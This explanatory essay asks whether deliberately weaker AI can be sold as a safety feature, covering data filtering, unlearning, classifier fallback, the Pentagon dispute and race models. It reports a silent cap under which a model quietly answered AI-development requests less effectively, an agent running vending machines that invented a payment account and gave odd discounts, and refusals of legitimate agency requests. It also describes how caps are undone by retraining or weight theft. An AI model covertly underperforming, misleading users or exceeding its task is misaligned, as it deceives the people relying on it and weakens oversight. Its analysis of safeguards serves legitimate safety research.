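# Is there a market for deliberately weaker AI sold as a safety feature?

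## What deliberately weaker AI is and what would count as a market for it

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model as two products at the same price. Claude Fable 5 is on general sale, and when its filters flag a request as cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answers instead. Claude Mythos 5 is open only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and it answers the cybersecurity requests directly.

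Fable 5 is a deliberately weaker AI system because Anthropic could have sold the same people a more capable one but judged the extra ability too dangerous. That decision presumably costs Anthropic money, since some customers would have paid for the ability. Anthropic might make up the loss if customers prefer the safer product, insurers charge less to cover it, or regulators require less of the company. Otherwise, a rival without the limit might take the sales.

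A *capability cap* is a deliberate limit that leaves an AI system less capable than its maker could have made it, either in general or in one field. A cap can restrict what customers can do with a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, uses the same model as Mythos, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. That model has hacking skills, but Fable 5's customers can't use them. The title of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is therefore accurate about the product but not the model.

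### Ways to impose a cap

The obvious way to keep a model bad at something is not to teach it. Language models learn first from a large body of text (pretraining) and then from practice on particular tasks, and a developer can leave things out at either stage. This creates a *trained-in cap*, a limit on ability that is part of the model itself.

Leaving a skill out of training does not reliably keep a model weak at it. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that it had intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still got much better at them, which Anthropic attributes to general gains in capability. In the company's own test, Opus 5 found software vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but turned them into working attacks in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic had gone further with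 an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, by experimenting during training with ways to "differentially reduce" its cyber skills. The announcement of that model gave no figure for the effect.

Filtering the pretraining text goes deeper. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) screened a training corpus with a list of keywords, in some versions using a small classifier to check the flagged documents, and then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models did far worse on questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge and no worse, as far as the team could measure, on unrelated subjects. When the team tried to train the knowledge back in, the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards could withstand. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*,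 Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on medical exam questions. On medical text it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, whereas filtering whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold reduction. Both kinds of filtering had larger effects in larger models, which is encouraging, though the largest one tested was still far smaller than a *frontier model*, meaning one at or near the highest capability available at the time.

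With filtering, the buyer loses the skill and any harmless material removed with it, which can be a lot. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that one biology classifier had to be so broad to catch 98% of the hazardous documents that more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The buyer can hardly see any of this, because a filtered model just looks ignorant from outside. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how much. The missing knowledge is hard to restore by further training but easy to supply in other ways. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, which a search tool can provide.

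A developer who discovers a dangerous skill only after training can try to remove it from the finished model, which is called unlearning, but so far this works badly. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested existing methods on models whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, using harmless skills as targets. None of the methods removed a skill selectively and kept it removed. After some edits, the model no longer stated certain facts but could still pick them out of a list. Other edits damaged related skills before they removed the target. When an edit did remove only the target skill, training on a handful of examples restored much of it. Unlearning therefore does little to stop a determined attacker, and it may also remove skills that the maker meant to leave for buyers.

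Shilov and colleagues tested a compromise between the two approaches. They set aside a small part of the network before training, let text on the unwanted subject change only that part, and deleted it at the end. Removing biology this way from a small model trained on Wikipedia took about 6% more computing, and restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as after a standard unlearning method. Strict filtering was equally hard to reverse but lost more of the model's other knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the same principle to models built from many specialised sub-networks, moving hazardous knowledge into a few that the developer can then remove. This is attractive to sellers because one training run could yield both a capped model for the public and a complete one for approved customers.

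With Fable 5, Anthropic gets the same two products without altering the model. Separate AI systems called classifiers read the requests, and flagged ones go to a weaker model instead of being refused. This is called *fallback*. Anthropic's Dianne Penn gave the example of a student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in some code and gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, according to Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*. The company tells users whenever fallback happens, so the cap is plainly visible, and it says more than 95% of sessions never involve one. Fallback mostly hurts users with *false positives*, which are harmless requests that a safeguard treats as dangerous. Biologists were affected most, since at launch most biology and chemistry requests fell back.

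The seller can turn off fallback at any time, and does so for vetted customers, who get a *restricted-access version*, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Everyone else can avoid fallback only by tricking the classifiers. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a trick that worked universally, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Someone who stole the model itself would not have to trick the classifiers, because they are not part of it.

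Limits on tools and autonomy restrict what a model can do with its knowledge without reducing that knowledge. For example, a developer can withhold web search, which closes the gap that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtered models, or make the system ask permission before it acts. The buyer loses time approving actions and notices the limit at every prompt, but can often switch it off. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, lets customers approve actions themselves, leave those decisions to Claude in "auto mode", or skip permissions altogether. Customers who leave such a limit on show some preference for it, but the seller has given up nothing by offering it.

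The bluntest method is to hold back the best model and sell a weaker one. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it put Opus 4.7 on general sale and kept the stronger Claude Mythos Preview for selected organisations. Buyers get a model that is weaker at everything, including harmless tasks. They know this only if the developer discloses that it is withholding a stronger one, and they can either wait for its release or go to a competitor.

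### Refusals, cheap models and accidents

Three other things look like caps and are easy to count as caps by mistake.

A *refusal policy* governs what a model will do, while a cap governs what the system can do. A model that declines to write a threatening letter may still be able to write one, so clever prompts or a little retraining can bring the behaviour back, as Rathi and Radford point out. Opus 5 is hard to classify because the same classifier can lead to either a weaker answer or a refusal. When it flags a cybersecurity request in Anthropic's own apps, the request falls back to Opus 4.8, but a company that connects its software directly to the model gets no answer unless it has turned fallback on. It seems best to call both a cap, because the classifier blocks whole kinds of work, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), even when the purpose is legitimate,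 whereas a refusal policy depends on the harm in the particular request.

A *cheap tier* is a smaller model that sells for less because it costs less to run, not because it is safer. Opus 5 causes trouble here too. It costs half as much as Fable 5 and comes close to it in general ability. Anthropic also withheld cyber training from it, and expects its classifiers to step in about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Someone who switches from Fable 5 to Opus 5 may want a smaller bill or fewer interruptions, and gets a trained-in cap into the bargain. Sales of Opus 5 therefore say next to nothing about demand for caps. (The price gap does not make it a *damaged good* either, a product made worse on purpose so that the seller can charge different buyers different prices, unless that was the motive.)

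Every model is also weak at something by accident, because nobody taught it, and such a gap counts as a cap only if the maker intended it. Outsiders cannot observe that intention. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, judged the model's cyber skill to be similar to its predecessor's, which is equally consistent with Anthropic holding the skill down and with the skill failing to improve. In Proud and Fram's experiments, removing a model's skill in the programming language Perl often removed its skill in a second language, Bash, too. A user could not tell the deliberate weakness from the accidental one, since the same edit caused both.

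### Bostrom's dilemma

The idea of deliberately weaker AI predates the products. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished capability control from motivation selection. As the EA Forum words it, the first restricts what an AI can do and the second restricts what it wants to do. One form of capability control was *stunting*, which meant running the AI on slow hardware, cutting its memory or narrowing the data it can process.

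Bostrom was skeptical of stunting AI systems. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for IEET, an institute for technology ethics, presents the objection as a dilemma. If a system is stunted too much, it is just another piece of "dumb" software, but if it is stunted too little, it overcomes its handicaps. Withholding data may also fail, because a sufficiently clever system that knew only about peptide chemistry might work out a good deal about everything else. Bostrom also saw a commercial problem with *boxing*, which means restricting the channels through which an AI can receive information and act. Boxing makes the AI less useful, and some sponsors and developers may not accept that.

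He was writing about a superintelligence that might turn on its makers. The caps of 2026 mostly guard against people who would misuse a much more modest system, so his dilemma only partly applies to them. It applies fully to a general handicap like the one *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposes, which would limit an AI's computing power and memory so that it does not exceed human abilities by several orders of magnitude. Such a handicap reduces usefulness and danger together. A cap in one field largely avoids this. Fable 5 led nearly all the benchmarks Anthropic tested, even though its classifiers kept it from making any progress on the company's hacking tests. The worry about withheld data has held up better, since Opus 5, which is nowhere near a superintelligence, picked up hacking skill that nobody had trained it in.

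*Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, adds that an unlimited AI can overtake a limited one as soon as somebody else is less careful, however well the cap works. The notes are about safety, but a company selling a capped product faces the same risk from its competitors, and it has to cover its costs in the meantime.

### Who might pay, and for what

Customers, insurers and regulators could each reward a seller for capping a product. Customers can pay more for the capped product or buy more of it. Insurers can charge lower premiums to firms that make or use it, or cover risks they would otherwise decline. Regulators can impose fewer duties on it, for instance by setting a *regulatory threshold*, a level of some measure, such as training compute, revenue, speed or weight, above which extra legal duties apply.

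A payment or other reward counts as a market for weaker AI only if whoever provides it knows about the cap, someone chose the capped product over an available stronger one, and the reward is given for the safety the cap brings. A customer who doesn't know that the developer filtered the training data is not paying for filtering. Most buyers of Fable 5 could not get Mythos 5, so their purchases show that they tolerate the cap, not that they want it. A law that exempts small companies, whose models happen to be weak, rewards those companies for their size rather than for the safety of their models.

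Prices could show whether the market rewards weaker AI, but they must be compared carefully. Developers sell access by the *token*, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, and charge a lower rate for what the customer sends than for what the model writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists rates of $8 and $40 per million tokens for the current version. The number of tokens in a job varies from model to model. Opus 4.7 kept its predecessor's rates but split the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens, so a customer could pay more for the same text.

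The last condition is probably the hardest to meet because of *external harm*, which is damage to people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. If a cap stops a stranger from using Fable 5 to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital benefits, but a law firm that pays for Fable 5 to read contracts gets nothing it would notice. Customers do have an obvious reason to pay for a limit that stops an AI agent from deleting their own files.

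## The view that customers will pay for limits

Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, expects the market to reward safe AI. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes her as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Her brother Dario, the chief executive, has long talked of a "race to the top", in which a company that does well by being careful pushes its rivals to be careful too.

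Neither of them was talking about capability caps in particular. There is a plausible case for selling caps, but most of it supports buying from a careful company, which is not the same as buying a weaker product. The argument is that AI accidents hurt the buyer as well as strangers, and that most work does not need a model stronger than the cap allows, so the buyer loses little by accepting one. Buyers can't inspect a model's safety for themselves, so they look for signs that the seller is careful, and a limit that visibly costs the seller money is a good sign. Cautious customers such as banks, hospitals and schools then choose that seller.

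### Damage that falls on the buyer

This view draws on the economics of product safety, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three were at OpenAI. If buyers know how safe a product is and care about it, they avoid dangerous products or pay less for them. A company that sells a dangerous product also damages its reputation and may face lawsuits, so one that expects to deal with the same customers for years has good reason to invest in safety. Askell and colleagues count lost performance among the drawbacks of safety, and give the example of a speed limit on self-driving cars, which is a capability cap.

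Proponents of this view argue that a well-informed buyer who cares about nobody else prefers the capped product when L + D > V, where L is the loss that the cap can be expected to save the buyer, D is any discount on the capped product, and V is the value to the buyer of the ability the cap removes. The formula omits harm to people other than the buyer, and critics of this view start from that omission.

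L can be large when an AI agent acts for the buyer. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, describes a test in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the vending machines in Anthropic's office. It told people to pay into an account that did not exist, stocked tungsten cubes, and offered a 25% discount to all Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. A shopkeeper would pay for an agent that could not change prices or place strange orders. They would want to loosen those limits as the agent improved, and would not care whether it could hack into a power station. Private losses are therefore a good argument for limits on tools and autonomy, which sellers already include as settings that the customer can switch off, but a much weaker argument for caps on hacking or biology, where L is close to zero for most buyers.

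Companies that put a model in front of their own customers are a partial exception. Kahn writes that many of Anthropic's business customers feel Claude is harder than its rivals to trick into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a bioweapon. A bioweapon would mostly hurt strangers, but the company whose chatbot gave the instructions would face press coverage and probably lawsuits. For such a company, L includes some of the harm to others, or at least the part that lawyers and journalists can trace back to it.

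### Tasks that do not need the strongest model

If V is tiny, even a small L makes the capped product the better buy. Daniela Amodei told Kahn that, depending on the task, "you might not need the Ferrari", because Anthropic's small Haiku models do some jobs as well as its largest model for a fraction of the price. The typical buyer can lose even less from a cap in one field than from using a small model, since most buyers would never ask for help with hacking.

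Such a cap doesn't benefit those buyers, though. Their only reason to choose the capped product would be the discount, and a cheap tier offers a discount without a cap. The Ferrari remark was about price, not safety.

For caps that weaken a model at everything, V is not tiny. Kahn found that most businesses would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. He thought this might change as the best models became more alike, which would help sellers of cheap models as much as sellers of capped ones.

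Some researchers argue that society could get most of what it wants from AI without building the most dangerous kind. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that systems lacking at least one of these could still help cure diseases or speed up engineering. His colleague Max Tegmark makes a similar case for "tool AI", powerful systems that people can reliably control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own, which would explain the world and estimate how likely things are but would not act.

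Even if these arguments are right that limited AI would be good enough, nobody might want to buy it. The proposals do not rely much on customer demand. Aguirre wants governments to cap computing power, and Bengio set up a non-profit, LawZero, to keep his research away from commercial pressure. If anything, customers in 2026 have been paying for more autonomy. According to TechCrunch's *Claude subscriptions are rising*, two of Anthropic's tools for delegating work to Claude, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, drove new subscriptions, and a feature that lets Claude operate a computer brought another surge.

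### A visible limit as a signal

The formula also assumes that buyers know L, but mostly they don't. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot judge directly. Buyers could wait to see which products cause accidents, but if an accident may be irreversible, that is a poor way to learn.

A visible limit might help customers recognize a careful seller sooner. The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a costly act can reveal a hidden quality if it costs more to those who lack the quality. Suppose customers will pay an extra amount P to a seller they believe is careful, and that refusing to sell hacking help costs a careful seller C and a careless one K. Customers can use the refusal to tell the two apart only if C < P < K. This could well hold. A careful company expects hacking help to lead eventually to lawsuits and scandal,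 so it gives up less by refusing than a company that counts only this year's revenue.

A limit is a poor signal of a seller's care if a careless seller can promise the same limit without losing sales. A developer that could not have built a good hacking model loses no sales by promising not to sell one. Trained-in caps are also a poor signal, because buyers cannot see them and a careless seller could claim to have them too. Anthropic's head of safeguards told Kahn that the company keeps some papers on dangerous viruses out of Claude's training data, but a bank choosing a model cannot check this. Fable 5's fallback is a better signal because buyers can see it. Vetted outsiders use Mythos 5, so Anthropic evidently did have capabilities to withhold.

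Anthropic itself weakened this signal when it launched Fable 5 with an additional limit that gave users no notice. When asked to help develop frontier language models, the model would keep answering, but less effectively. The company disclosed the limit in its launch documents and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the episode showed the company was able and willing to alter a model silently to suit its policy preferences. If some limits are hidden, a buyer who gets a bad answer without a notice can no longer tell whether it is a mistake or a deliberate limit.

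The bank wants to know whether the model will leak its files, and even a fully believable cap on the model's hacking ability is only indirect evidence of that. To rely on it, the bank has to assume that a company careful to protect strangers is also careful to protect its customers.

### Safety as a commercial strength

There is some evidence that cautious customers make that assumption. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed the company towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. By late 2025 Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and was earning slightly more than OpenAI from companies that build on its models.

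It is less clear what they were paying for. Anthropic's executives say that safety and reliability are practically the same thing. Kate Jensen, who heads its Americas business, said customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, and that their test is "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" A capped model sometimes fails that test by design, so wanting reliability is an odd reason to buy one. Kahn himself attributes Claude's success largely to better performance, above all in programming. The drug maker Novo Nordisk, for example, built a system around Claude that cut the time needed to prepare clinical trial reports from 12 to 15 weeks down to 10 to 15 minutes. Customers like these were buying a more capable model from a company they also trusted.

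Thompson's account of Anthropic's strength hardly depends on customers wanting limits. He thinks AI developers must get closer to users and collect more of their data, or free models will turn their product into a commodity, and that Anthropic can do both in the name of safety. With Fable 5, it began keeping all usage data for 30 days, even for businesses to which it had promised to keep none, and said it needed the data to catch people tricking the safeguards. Thompson suspects it will eventually train on the data too, though Anthropic says it will not. He believes the company is sincere and that the approach works for this reason, because researchers want to join a company with a mission and the resulting policies happen to be good for business. He compares Anthropic with Apple and finds it alarming as well as impressive.

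If Thompson is right, safety helps Anthropic recruit and gives it the freedom to adopt useful policies, so a cap could be worthwhile even if no customer likes it. Some of these policies make the buyer less safe. A hospital that wants its records deleted at once is worse off under a 30-day retention rule, even if the rule benefits everyone else.

Dario Amodei has been less optimistic about the economics than the phrase "race to the top" suggests. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported, he said that Anthropic was under huge commercial pressure and that "we make it even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff". If the race to the top works and rivals copy the limit, it no longer distinguishes the seller, and the extra amount P disappears. That would be a success for Amodei, who wants the whole industry to change, but the seller would have to recover the cost of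 the cap in some other way.

### The Pentagon dispute

The most dramatic evidence that the public rewards restraint comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the agreement's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for instance, but they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

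That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them and kept those two. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data the government can buy. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them and would put American soldiers and civilians at risk.

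His point about weapons is the private-benefit argument again, because the buyer's own soldiers would be among those hurt. The Pentagon preferred to judge the risk itself. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that he had many other vendors, and gave the company three days to agree. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon was also worried about depending on one supplier, since until recently Claude had been the only AI model cleared for classified work.

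Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department, the health department and several other agencies had begun phasing out Claude. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion. The company warned that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue if the measures stayed in place.

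Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal contained the same core safeguards that Anthropic had wanted, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. If Altman was right, a rival had copied Anthropic's limits, much as the race to the top predicts, but if Amodei was right, the Pentagon had found a supplier willing to drop them.

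The courts have since reversed part of the damage. The district court suspended the measures in March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But a federal appeals court upheld a separate label under a 2018 law by two votes to one on 25 September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to grant it. If the district court is right that the government was punishing criticism, the lost business overstates the cost of the limits themselves. The negotiations suggest that it is right, since a Pentagon official wrote on 4 March, after the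 ban, that the two sides were "very close".

Many consumers, meanwhile, turned to Claude. It reached first place in Apple's American app store on 28 February, and more than a million people a day signed up the following week, according to Anthropic figures reported in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). TechCrunch's *Claude's consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle* gives a third-party estimate of 11.3 million daily users on 2 March, up from about 5 million at the start of February. Some people left ChatGPT in protest. Uninstalls of the app ran 295% above their usual level, according to figures cited in Knop's *After dispute with Pentagon*.

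The dispute does not explain all of this growth. Claude was 42nd in the app store before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, and it had entered the top ten before Amodei's refusal. The new tools were also attracting subscribers. ChatGPT still had more downloads on 1 March, about 312,000 to Claude's 186,000, by an estimate in Digiday. A sign-up is also a weak commitment, since many people use several chatbots at once. In the survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), fewer than one in five respondents used only one.

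*Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may fit together better than critics had assumed. That seems fair about the company's reputation, but the surge is not evidence of demand for weaker AI. Both disputed restrictions limited Claude's use, not its capability. The district court described them as "purely contractual", and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The clauses did not make Claude any less capable, so the people who downloaded it in March were rewarding Anthropic for refusing something to somebody else, without giving up anything themselves for the sake of safety.

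The customer bound by the limits went to a competitor. It had also complained about restrictions inside the model, which are closer to a cap. The appeals court noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to get the model to do the job. The government remained interested in the strongest model. In April, with the dispute still in court, Amodei was discussing Mythos with White House officials, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it, according to news reports cited by the district court.

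## The view that competition removes limits unless liability or law makes them pay

The terms of OpenAI's contract are disputed, but the Pentagon could drop Anthropic because another seller was ready to replace it. Many people think competition will eventually remove every limit that buyers dislike, because a company that keeps one loses customers to a company that doesn't. If the harm falls on strangers, neither the buyer nor the seller has much reason to object. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of language models trained to compete for audiences, notes that the public usually suffers harms such as disinformation, and that companies are held accountable for them only when a court finds them liable.

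By the same reasoning, a company that cares only about money will keep the cap if courts or governments make selling the dangerous ability expensive enough. Made-up numbers are the easiest way to see how expensive that has to be.

### The sellers' choice

Suppose two companies sell similar models and share a market worth 100. If both cap their models, or neither does, each gets 50. If only one does, some of its customers leave for the stronger model, so the capped seller gets 35 and its rival 65. An uncapped seller also expects to pay something for the damage its model does, in lawsuits and fines. Call this expected liability L. (Here L is a cost to the seller, not the buyer's loss.) A seller's income then depends on both companies' choices:

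| | Rival caps | Rival does not cap |
|---|---|---|
| Seller caps | 50 | 35 |
| Seller does not cap | 65 − L | 50 − L |

In either column, removing the cap brings in 15 and costs L. So whatever its rival does, a seller does better without the cap when L is below 15 and with the cap when L is above 15.

At L = 10, both sellers remove their caps and get 40 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. There is no such dilemma at L = 0, because the sellers get 50 each with or without caps. Only strangers lose when the caps are removed, so the sellers have no shared interest in restraint.

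The difference matters if the companies face the same choice every year and each keeps its cap only as long as the other does. The first to drop its cap gains 15 − L that year, then loses L every year after because both companies now sell uncapped models. At L = 5, it gains 10 once and loses 5 each year after, which leaves it worse off if it plans more than a few years ahead. At L = 0, there is no later loss, so even a company that plans far ahead has no reason to keep its cap. Some liability, even well below 15, therefore gives both companies a reason to keep their caps.

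The game assumes that buyers spend just as much when every model on sale is capped, which favors caps. If they spent only 80, each capped seller would get 40, and both would prefer a market without caps unless L exceeded 10.

### The buyer's choice

Suppose a company uses AI to write and test software. A cap on the AI's hacking skills would cost the company 100 in lost output. It would save the company 30 in expected losses, say from an agent damaging its own systems, and would save other people 200. Society as a whole would gain 130, but the company would lose 70, so it would refuse the cap.

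The buyer changes its mind and accepts the cap if the law charges it for more than 35% of the harm to others, even if it doesn't care about them. At exactly 35%, accepting the cap saves it 70 in charges, which together with its own savings of 30 equals the lost output of 100.

The law could make the seller pay instead. A seller that was liable for 40% of the harm would have to add 80 to the price of the uncapped model. The capped model would then be 80 cheaper, and the buyer would choose it for the discount. This works only if the seller passes the cost on to buyers, and a company competing for market share may well absorb it instead.

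Thirty-five per cent could be a lot to ask of the courts. Someone whose hospital records leak has to find out that an AI helped the attacker, identify the AI, and show that its maker or user was at fault. If victims recover their losses in one case out of four, the charge is 25% and the buyer still refuses. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which deals with AI that gives legal help, describes this problem even for customers who know which product harmed them. Proving liability often costs more than it is worth, and providers write contracts that limit what they owe, though strangers such as the patient have not signed those contracts.

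### When the racers share the danger

Both examples leave out accidents bad enough to ruin the sellers themselves. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this situation, and in most of them fear of such an accident makes companies more careful even without legal pressure, but not careful enough. Restraint in these models means slower development or more safety work rather than a cap on a finished product, but like a cap, it weakens a company's position against rivals.

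Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

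Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Giving up a little safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. Giving up safety also adds risk in the one case out of n where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety (s = 1) if that figure is above 1. With µ = 1, two bitterly hostile teams (e = 1) choose s = ½, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five such teams choose s = ⅕, which gives an 80% chance. If the two teams are only half as hostile (e = ½), they take no risk.

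So teams that would suffer from a disaster as much as anyone still risk one, partly because they fear losing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a bleaker result about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, finds the same logic in the rivalry between the United States and China. Ruin that strikes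 everyone doesn't affect either side's choice, and only a loss that falls specifically on the side that races can stop it.

That is close to an argument for liability, and the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) can be used to roughly quantify it. The model follows three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. One lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that finish earlier have better odds of winning, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. In this model, racing labs use half their computing power for research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

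The labs depart from the common rule because each wants the prize and counts only a third of the danger its research creates for the industry. If each lab had to count all of that danger, for example by having to compensate the other two, research would fall from 50% of computing power to 3.1%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33%. That is a big improvement, but the risk would still be more than five times as high as under the common rule, because the prize would still reward speed. Removing that reward instead, while each lab still counted only a third of the danger, would lower the risk to 12%.

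These figures are scenarios rather than forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to race at that pace, so the model can't show whether real labs are in such a race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. In that case, the prize explains less of the gap than the uncounted danger does, when their effects are averaged over the order in which they are removed.

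A single careful company does not achieve much in Gan's model. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction in risk is about 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and told UChicago Harris that a firm's credible commitment to go slowly should make its competitors slow down too. Gan's algebra suggests that, for small changes, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of the business and speed up if it is small. Nobody has measured this for AI companies, so it seems unwise to rely on either reaction.

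### Why more danger can mean more restraint

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), fear of a disaster can restrain competing firms if it is strong enough. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top speed of development.

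The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as it actually is. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), keeping pace with safety forever is not stable, because either firm would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and racing at full speed is not. Between these boundaries, both are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the lower boundary is 0.5 and the upper one is 1.

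Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when the danger is mild, much as the sellers in the game with L = 0 had nothing to protect. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm counts only its own lost profits, and they add that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms bore any of the losses to society. Liability would make firms bear some of those losses. It would matter most for dangers that are serious for the public but survivable for the company, which probably include most of the misuse that caps guard against.

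Restraint is also easier to sustain when rivals can see what each other is developing. A firm that can develop a stronger model in secret before releasing it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can't restart development once they stop. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

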